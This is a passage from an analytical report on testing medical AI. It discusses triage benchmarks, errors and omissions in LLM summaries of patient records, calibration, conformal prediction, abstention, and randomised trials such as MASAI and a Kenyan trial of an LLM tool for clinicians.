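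The answer format can matter too. After a study reported that consumer health AI often under-triaged patients, recommending less urgent care than they needed, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested leading models on 17 new scenarios. In one condition, the models received messages in a patient's style and replied in their own words, without a list of options. Two LLMs then sorted the replies into four levels of urgency. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy differed by four percentage points between formats. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026) investigates the same effect, partly by shuffling the order of the options. Patients do not give a chatbot options A to D, so a forced choice can make a model look more or less safe than it is in use.

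### Errors in summaries of patient records

Hospitals also use LLMs to summarise patient records, since some patients' records are too long for any doctor to read in full before an appointment. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chat window that Stanford built into its records system. It became available to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025. The team sampled 10% of the conversations from the first 12 weeks and found 719 summaries. They used an automated method to split each summary into single claims and compare these with the record.

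The summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each, of which 0.73 were hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. When the team read examples from an earlier pilot, most of the errors were about the order of events, laboratory values and other numbers, who had done what, or the general plan of care (for example, tests for a lung problem described as tests for a heart problem).

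The figure of 2.33 is hard to judge without knowing how many claims each summary contained or how many of the errors could have harmed someone. It also doesn't count omissions, because a method that starts from the claims in a summary cannot find what is missing from it.

Omissions may be the bigger problem. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten doctors at UC San Diego on an AI tool's 147 summaries of real records, collected before the tool went into use. The doctors reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations or errors five times. One summary left out the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although it was in one of the notes the tool had summarised. One of the five errors was serious. The summary listed a heart valve problem as moderate when it was listed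 as severe in the notes.

That tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 and could process only a few notes at a time, which caused some of the gaps. But newer models still omit things. epocrates describes a ten-week pilot at another Stanford unit, in which a tool built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted discharge summaries for 11 doctors. Stanford (2026) reports that errors were rare, but according to TechTarget, the researchers regarded high omission rates as the biggest remaining hurdle. Omissions are harder for a doctor to catch than false statements, because nothing in the text prompts her to look for an operation that the summary leaves out.

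Doctors' summaries have faults too, so a fair test compares LLM summaries with them. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that reviewers at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a doctor and one by an LLM, and found no significant difference in correctness. Even so, both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the LLM's in 85.3%.

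Summaries can also be inconsistent. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on Epic's summary tool in seven hospitals. When the tool regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 38% of 385 pairs. The 12% in the headline is less reliable because it comes from an automatic detector that the researchers had validated against doctors' judgements on just five summaries.

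### A test plan for a chatbot

A health service might want to put a chatbot on its website to tell people how urgently they need care, and to let its doctors use the same model to summarise records. It can run the cheapest tests first and stop as soon as the model fails one.

The first stage tests *knowledge*. Exam questions are good enough to reject weak models. The health service should then write its own cases, which cannot have been in any model's training data, and have the chatbot answer in free text, as it will on the website. If an LLM judges the replies, doctors should mark a sample to check whether they agree with it. A high score at this stage means only that the model is worth testing further.

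To test consistency, doctors could take 50 cases that need emergency care, write each in four wordings with the same medical facts, and run each wording four times. That makes 800 replies, but replies to the same case are not independent, so the rule of three applies to the 50 cases. Even if every reply were correct, the test would rule out only a failure rate above about 6% of such cases. The test also needs mild cases, to catch a chatbot that sends everybody to hospital, and pairs of messages that differ in one fact that should change the advice, such as whether a headache came on suddenly.

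Developers are more likely to skip the test with real users than any other, but Bean and colleagues' evidence indicates that neither exam questions nor simulated patients can replace it. The health service should randomly assign members of the public to the chatbot or to their usual sources, and record what the model advises when given the full case, what it advises in conversation, and what the person decides to do. If the advice gets worse in conversation, the chatbot needs to ask better questions. If people get good advice and don't follow it, the chatbot needs to put it more plainly. Bean and colleagues recruited English speakers through an online platform, so a health service should deliberately recruit people who rarely use the internet or who speak little English. The chatbot should go on the website only if its users make better decisions than the control group.

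For summaries, the last step is a test on live records. Before seeing the model's summary, a doctor reads the full record of a randomly chosen patient and lists the facts any summary must include. She can then count the omissions and false statements and note which could have changed the patient's treatment. Other doctors should do the same for summaries that colleagues wrote by hand. Waiting for complaints can't replace this test, since only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any feedback. The health service also has to track what its doctors use the model for. At Stanford, only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched a task in the set of benchmarks that had helped the hospital choose its models, so it had no benchmark results for the other ten.

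## Getting the model to signal when it may be wrong

The tests described so far measure how often a model is right over many cases. A doctor looking at one output needs to know how likely that output is to be wrong, and researchers have studied this much less. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in healthcare dealt explicitly with uncertainty. A model can signal that it may be wrong by attaching a probability to its answer, by listing several diagnoses instead of one, or by passing the case to a person. It can also flag an input as unlike its training data.

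### Checking and repairing probabilities

To check calibration, testers group patients whose stated risks are similar and compare each group's average stated risk with the share who turned out to have the condition. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients:

| Patients in group | Average stated risk | Share with the condition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| 300 | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
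| 100 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

Calibration is usually summarized by the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed risk, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.4 percentage points, or 0.044. This looks small even though the model exaggerates risk by 20 points for the 100 patients whom doctors are most likely to treat. Cabitza and colleagues therefore want testers to check calibration around the thresholds where doctors make decisions, as well as overall.

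Developers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. They use data from held-out patients to fit a curve that converts the model's scores into better probabilities. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve, and *isotonic regression* fits a stepped curve that never falls. Eniolade tried both on five models trained on records from an Indian hospital to detect chronic kidney disease. All five had an AUROC of 1 on the 61 test patients, yet one, a logistic regression, had an ECE of 0.345, which isotonic regression reduced to 0.022. But Platt scaling raised another model's ECE from 0.031 to 0.307, so developers should test the repaired model on patients they did not use for the repair.

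A well-calibrated model may still not be useful. In the invented hospital where 40 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a program that gives everyone a 4% risk is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between patients. A calibrated model can also be unfair. Suppose a model gives a 20% risk to every patient in a group with equal numbers of men and women, but 30% of the women and 10% of the men have the condition. The estimate is right on average, but if doctors treat only patients whose estimated risk is at least 25%, none of the women will be treated, even though their true risk is 30%.

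### Conformal prediction step by step

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's probabilities into a list of diagnoses that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the standard recipe, which looks like this with 99 patients:

1. Collect 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not learn from. These are the calibration cases.
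2. Give each one a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, calculate the same score for every possible diagnosis and return each one whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the model gives a new X-ray a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure, 10% of lung cancer and 5% of being normal, the scores are one minus each probability, or 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. The list is pneumonia and heart failure.

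The guarantee assumes that the new patient is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that the 100 patients could equally well have arrived in any order. The score of her true diagnosis is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It passes the cut-off if it is among the 90 smallest, so her list has at least a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. This chance is called *coverage*. For *n* calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the cut-off is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest calibration score, where the brackets mean rounding up.

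This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to an opaque network as well as to a simple formula. It also applies to a terrible model, but the lists will be long. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the lists are random selections of diagnoses, large enough to include the right one 90% of the time.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. With a particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%, and with 1,000 cases, between 88% and 92%.

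A list that contains the true diagnosis can still mislead if the other diagnoses on it are implausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared lists for 438 cervical smear images with the labels of four experts. The lists often included classes that no expert had chosen and poorly matched the experts' disagreements, so checking only whether the true class was on the list had made the method look better than it was.

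### Coverage for whom?

Suppose the lists contain the right diagnosis for 93% of patients in nine tenths of the population and for 63% in the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, but a patient in the smaller group has a 37% chance that the right diagnosis is missing from her list.

A patient would like a guarantee for patients exactly like her, but nobody can give one without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. It sets out a theorem, which earlier researchers had proved, that if a method guarantees 95% coverage for practically every individual, whatever the true pattern in the population, its intervals must be infinitely wide on average. The theorem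 is a mathematical form of the reference-class problem and applies to features that vary continuously, such as exact laboratory values. No earlier patient matches the new one on all of these features, so unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, we can learn nothing about her from earlier patients.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Guaranteeing this requires intervals almost as wide as if everyone were given a 99.5% interval, which would usually be too wide to help the doctor.

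Researchers can guarantee coverage for groups named in advance. The simplest way is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group, or for each diagnosis so that the 90% guarantee also holds for a rare disease. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases, because with fewer the method includes every possible diagnosis, and it needs far more for stable coverage. The groups also can't overlap with this method. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) removed that restriction, so a hospital could have guarantees for women, for smokers and for people over 80 at the same time. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to overlapping groups defined by both the patient's features and the diagnosis, such as older people with severe disease.

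One drawback is larger prediction sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the method of Gibbs and colleagues produced sets much larger than necessary, partly because its guarantee is stronger. The method also doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to specify.

### Passing cases to a person

A hospital can also let the model abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a clinician. A stricter confidence threshold usually means fewer errors among the cases the model answers but more cases for staff. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%. This rule works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated around that level.

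In the best case, a model can avoid many errors by referring a few cases to a doctor. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes a model that misclassified 34 of 1,000 scans. When 18 of its answers were withheld, 12 of which were wrong, the error rate among the rest fell to 2.2%, from 3.4% overall. The other 22 errors remained, and a doctor who knows that the system refers doubtful cases may be less likely to look for them.

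Abstention would have left clinicians much more work in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, which tested a model on gut images whose resolution differed from that of the training images. Accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when the model answered only the quarter of cases it was surest about. Most of the improvement came from recognising normal images. Within that quarter, the model caught only 61% of the abnormal images. Clinicians would have had to read the other three quarters, which contained most of the abnormalities still to be found.

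Models also defer some kinds of scan more often than others. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that deferring 30% of scans cut complete failures to outline a tumour from 28.8% to 7.2%. Two thirds of the deferred scans had tumours smaller than 5 millilitres. In 22 of the 35 deferred scans, the model had outlined nothing, which a simple automatic check could have detected. If small tumours also take a radiologist longer to outline, deferring 30% of the scans would leave the radiologist with more than 30% of the work.

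Savings in staff time can therefore be modest. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* simulated a pathway in which a model ruled out cancer in the scans it was most certain about. Radiologists' workload could fall by 20% at one centre and 10% at another without loss of sensitivity, but only if the hospitals accepted a drop in specificity of up to 10 percentage points. When the drop was limited to 5 points, the benefit was not statistically significant at any of the three centres.

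### Recognising an unfamiliar input

All of these methods work best when the model is uncertain between diagnoses it was trained on, and less well when the input is unlike its training data. A chest X-ray model trained on four diagnoses must divide 100% among those four, so it may give pneumonia 95% even for an X-ray of a foot. The probabilities compare the four diagnoses with each other and do not measure whether any of them fits. Conformal lists have the same weakness, and in the cervical smear study they were better at reflecting ambiguity than at detecting unfamiliar images.

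Developers can add a separate detector that scores how unusual each input is. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to choose its cut-off so that it flags at most, say, 5% of familiar inputs. That limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, which depends largely on whether the score responds to what makes them unusual. A score that responds to lighting will flag badly lit photographs of skin, but it may miss a rare tumour photographed in good light. Developers can't collect examples of every kind of unusual input in advance, because some, such as cases of a new disease, don't exist yet.

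Unfamiliar inputs may also be rare. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is unfamiliar and the detector catches every one, a 5% false-alarm rate still means about 50 false alarms for each correct one.

An unusual input doesn't always cause an error. A detector may flag every image from a new scanner even though the change makes no difference to the diagnosis. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found something similar in supply-chain data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and the size of the detected shift hardly predicted the loss.

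### The confidence an LLM states

An LLM can state how confident it is in an answer, but for older models that number was almost useless for spotting wrong answers. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia et al., 2025) tested 12 LLMs on 1,965 questions and found that their confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The weaker models tended to be more confident.

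More recent models do better, although those tested have since been replaced too. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six LLMs 2,000 exam questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.06, compared with 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o, the highest. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4% against 88.6%) but overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094.

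A model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time is too cautious, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't imply confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions, as Boie and colleagues say it does. Their comparison of specialties is more worrying. Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of a few hundredths by chance, but probably not 0.141. A doctor who asks mostly about prevention would not see this problem in a single overall figure.

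Exam questions always include the right answer. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, took 500 of them and replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer":

| | Right on normal questions | Average confidence | Chose "insufficient information" after the change | Average confidence after the change | Wrong with high confidence after the change |
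|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 100% | 76% |

GPT-5 abstained only half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell by 12 points and it made far fewer confident errors. A hospital that looked only at abstentions would have picked the wrong model. The test is also a little unfair, since the questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, but the correct answer was missing from the options.

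Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the normal questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence barely changed, which they count as a failure. But the warnings removed no information and accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should have stayed about the same.

Other ways of getting a confidence figure also have problems. An LLM computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* examines these probabilities as an alternative to stated confidence, because LLMs mostly state figures between 80 and 100 in steps of five. The two measures can differ widely. When the right answer was removed from the options, Llama 3 stated 97% confidence on average, while its internal probabilities gave the chosen option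 only 28%. Some companies do not let users see these probabilities, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that rewording the request for a confidence figure did not reliably help on questions about medical images. One model it tested, Qwen3-VL-32B, had an average confidence of 100% on a set of closed questions but got 80% of them right, so its confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Training can improve calibration, but in *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which used two small models, stated confidence still did not separate right answers from wrong ones on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning.

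### When the patients change

Every method here learns from past cases when a model is likely to be wrong, so a change in patients or equipment can make the warnings unreliable along with the model. Eniolade ran his repaired kidney models on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. About 24% of them had kidney disease, against 62.5% in the Indian data, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing and were filled in with typical Indian values. This was a harsher test than most hospitals would run. Calibration errors rose to between 0.68 and 0.76, and conformal coverage fell to between 21% and 25%, against a target of 90%.

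The logistic regression returned exactly one diagnosis for every patient, as a confident model would, so its output gave no warning that it was wrong. Its coverage of 23.7% equals the share of patients with kidney disease, which is what we would see if it had diagnosed everyone with it. With another model, built from decision trees, the share of patients for whom no diagnosis passed the cut-off rose from 3% in the Indian test data to 53% in Boston, which was a warning sign.

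Smaller shifts can do damage that is harder to see. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models that grade diabetic eye disease on one collection of photographs and tested them on two others. The models' lists of possible grades included the right one about as often as intended on the original collection, but only 63% to 68% of the time on one of the others, where the target was 90%. On the remaining collection, the lists were least reliable for severe disease, and one model's included the right grade for only 75% of severe cases against a target of 95%. Requiring the grades on each list to be adjacent raised this to 94.5%, but the lists then contained an average of three of the five possible grades.

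| Signal | How a shift breaks it | What shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Stated risks become too high or too low | Average stated risk differs from the share of recent patients with the condition |
| Conformal list | The right diagnosis is missing more often than promised | Coverage falls on recent cases with known diagnoses; sometimes there are more empty or longer lists |
| Abstention | The model answers wrongly with high confidence | A doctor finds more errors in a random sample of answered cases; sometimes the model passes on more cases |
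| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | It misses changes that its score does not respond to | More flags than the chosen false-alarm rate; a missed change gives no sign |
| LLM's stated confidence | It stays high while accuracy falls | Confidence is much the same for right and wrong answers that doctors have marked |

The most dependable signs that the model may be wrong require known diagnoses, which may take weeks or months to arrive. Empty lists and extra referrals appear immediately, but as the logistic regression shows, their absence is only weak evidence that the model is right.

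If the hospital knows what has changed, it can sometimes correct for it. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, half the calibration cases are infants and half are adults, but only 5% of the scanner's future patients will be infants. Each infant's score should then count a tenth as much, and each adult's 1.9 times as much. This restores the guarantee only if patients with the same features still have the same chances of each disease. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, reports that coverage stayed near 85% even with a correction of this kind, against a target of 95%.

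A better remedy is to recalibrate on fresh cases from the new setting. In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) raised coverage on recordings of brain activity by more than 20 percentage points by personalising the calibration. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* used 1,000 labelled cells from an outside collection to set a new cut-off, and coverage on another 1,000 from the same collection was 90.2%, against a target of 90%. A hospital that can label that many of its own cases need not assume that its patients resemble the developer's.

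## Testing whether patients do better

A model can be accurate on a hospital's own patients, give well-calibrated probabilities and still leave those patients no better off. They benefit only if the model's output changes their treatment and the change helps.

The invented sepsis alert flags 24 of the 40 septic patients among 1,000. Suppose doctors are already treating 14 of the 24 when the alert sounds, and nurses respond promptly for 6 of the other 10. If earlier antibiotics save 1 in 20 such patients, the alert prevents 0.3 deaths per 1,000 patients. Raising its sensitivity from 60% to 80% would increase that to 0.4 if the other proportions stayed the same. Getting nurses to respond promptly for all 10 would increase it to 0.5 without changing the model. Harm from the 163 false alarms, such as from unneeded antibiotics, could cancel out a benefit this small.

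To find out how a model affects patients, researchers have to compare patients treated with and without it, which for years they rarely did. Harvard Medical School's *AI in randomized clinical trials* describes a review that found only 41 randomised trials of clinical AI, after a decade in which more than 50,000 articles on AI and medicine had appeared.

### Whom to randomise

Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, accept that randomised trials are the best way to estimate an average effect, but argue that trials of AI face problems that randomising patients does not solve. One problem is that the AI affects patients only through clinicians, and early trials often had only four to eight of them. If a trial has three senior and three junior doctors, and three of the six are randomly chosen to get the AI, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all the seniors end up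 in the same group. This matters because the effect of the AI can depend on the doctor's experience. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis that Genin and Grote cite, junior doctors benefited a lot from AI support, while experienced doctors benefited only slightly and did worse with it when they had already been confident.

Genin and Grote would randomise each pairing of doctor and patient, so that every doctor works sometimes with the AI and sometimes without it. This design suits a tool that marks polyps on a screen better than an LLM that gives advice, because a clinician may remember the advice when she sees her next patient without the LLM. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenya, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues therefore randomised 103 clinicians, so that each had the tool either for the whole trial or not at all.

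Randomising clinicians requires a larger trial, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so provide less information than unrelated patients would. If each clinician sees *m* patients and ρ measures how alike their results are, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 90 patients per clinician and a factor of 1.5, so 9,000 patients would provide about as much information as 6,000 unrelated ones.

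### The comparison, and updates during the trial

If a model will assist doctors, the trial should compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't. Genin and Grote worry that doctors without the model may work harder than usual to outperform it. They call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in folklore who raced a steam drill.

In 2020 a team testing AI for colonoscopy tried to prevent this by hiding from doctors whether they had real AI support. The control group got a sham system that put alerts on bubbles, faeces and other things that look like polyps. Genin and Grote object that this compares AI with sabotage, which exaggerates AI's benefit and puts patients at risk. They suggest having a human colleague produce the control group's alerts and adding a third group that gets no alerts.

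Doctors may also not need to be unaware of the AI, because in ordinary use they will know it is there, and any extra vigilance or laziness that results is part of its effect. It is more important that the people who judge the outcomes don't know which group a patient was in. In the Kenyan trial, none of the patients, the staff who telephoned them afterwards or the doctors who classified the outcomes knew. Even so, a control group may try harder while researchers are watching, and a new tool may get unusual attention. Genin and Grote therefore want trials to run for longer than a few weeks and to track how the effect changes.

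They do not say how to handle models that, unlike drugs, can change during a trial. The simplest policy is to freeze the version and allow only urgent safety fixes. If an update is unavoidable, researchers can record its date and report results before and after it separately. Each comparison remains fair because both groups were enrolling patients at the same time, but an average over both periods describes a mix of versions that no future patient will get. Agweyu and colleagues report using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began on 22 April, so their model may have changed in the first weeks.

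### Which outcome to count

Genin and Grote warn against relying on *surrogate* outcomes, which are measures such as diagnostic accuracy that stand in for patients' health. For example, AI-assisted colonoscopy finds more very small polyps. Finding them is likely to lead to further procedures, but whether it prevents cancer is debatable.

Deaths clearly matter but are often too rare for a trial to detect a difference. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients at the invented hospital die of sepsis without the alert and 9.7 in 1,000 die with it. A trial would need about 1.7 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Researchers therefore usually measure an outcome that is more common than death and closer to patients' health than accuracy is.

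### MASAI and the 20% margin

For breast screening, a good outcome to measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. They tend to be aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used this outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* for MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that in the AI group, a program's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and that the program also marked suspicious areas.

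| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading work fell by 44%. Because the AI saves radiologists so much time, a health service might adopt it even if it were no better at preventing interval cancers, as long as it was not much worse. MASAI was therefore a *non-inferiority* trial. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, or 2.11 per 1,000 instead of 1.76. The estimated ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because the whole interval is below 1.20.

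This result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, and a difference of this size would often arise by chance (*p* = 0.41). Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) nevertheless credits the AI with a 12% reduction. The researchers, quoted in Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (2026), say that the trial was not powered to show superiority. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but none of those differences is big enough to rule out chance.

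The 20% margin is also a value judgement. It allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, which a health service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably reject.

The increase in sensitivity is statistically clearer (*p* = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Calculating from the table gives about 340 cancers found by screening in the AI group and 260 in the control group, or roughly 420 and 355 with interval cancers included. Randomisation should have put about equal numbers of women with cancer in each group. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round anyway, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may be cancers that would never have caused trouble, so treating them only does harm. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. According to Lund University, the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that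 had not spread to the lymph nodes, which fits early detection but does not rule out overdiagnosis. If the AI group has about 65 fewer cancers at the next round, most of the extra ones were early finds.

MASAI has also not shown whether fewer women will die. It covered one AI product, one make of mammography machine and one screening round, and the radiologists had moderate to high experience. A hospital that lets a newly qualified radiologist read mammograms alone could get a different result.

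Not every AI tool passes such a test. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence augmented decision making failed to show non inferiority* describes a randomised trial by Upton and colleagues in which clinicians used heart ultrasound to decide which patients to refer for imaging of the coronary arteries. Decisions made with AI did not meet the non-inferiority margin, so the trial could not rule out that they were unacceptably worse, though it did not prove that they were worse.

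### AI Consult in Kenya

Agweyu and colleagues tested an LLM on a much wider range of problems. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o as she writes them. It then shows green for no concerns, yellow for minor concerns or red for critical ones, with advice she may ignore. Officers in the control group used the same record system without the tool.

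The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the LLM and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, a crude odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the LLM, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the result.

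Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the likely cause is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the LLM and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows what this can do:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
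| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients went to the clinic where failures are common. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also stops a few busy officers with many failures from dominating the total.

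The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is still weak evidence. There were only 196 failures, fewer than two per officer, which is too few to estimate any one officer's usual rate well. Both the crude and the adjusted results are compatible with no effect. In absolute terms, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Rare harms were even harder to assess, because detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospitalisations would take more than 100,000 patients. There were 14 such events with the LLM and 17 without, and the reviewers attributed none of them to the LLM.

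### Better notes and unheeded alerts

A panel of Kenyan family doctors also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the LLM, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Agweyu and colleagues call this strong evidence of better care. But when they measured what officers did, they found no clear improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or in care for high blood pressure or malnourished children. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 feverish patients in the antibiotic comparison. The ratings may also partly reflect better writing, since the tool prompts officers to record more. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the LLM's running cost of 4 cents.

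The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts suggests that some of the potential benefit was lost because officers often did not fully follow sound advice. The panel judged the LLM's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' choice was justified only 28.4% of the time. Genin and Grote call for this kind of evidence, saying that researchers should find out how an AI changes decisions as well as whether outcomes differ.

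### An earlier study of the same tool

Penda and OpenAI had reported much more encouraging results a year earlier. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the same clinics, where Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half of the officers in each clinic. Doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which had used the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

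The two studies measured different things. The reported figures imply that the raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. In follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients treated without it said they were not feeling better, against 3.8% of those treated with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls, but most of the errors the raters saw did not seem to affect how patients felt a week later. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. The raters also agreed with each other only moderately better than chance.

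Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading outcome. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9% against 12.3%), probably because they got the medicine they wanted. A tool that stopped unnecessary antibiotics might therefore look worse on a measure of repeat visits, and the later trial counted some repeat visits as treatment failures.

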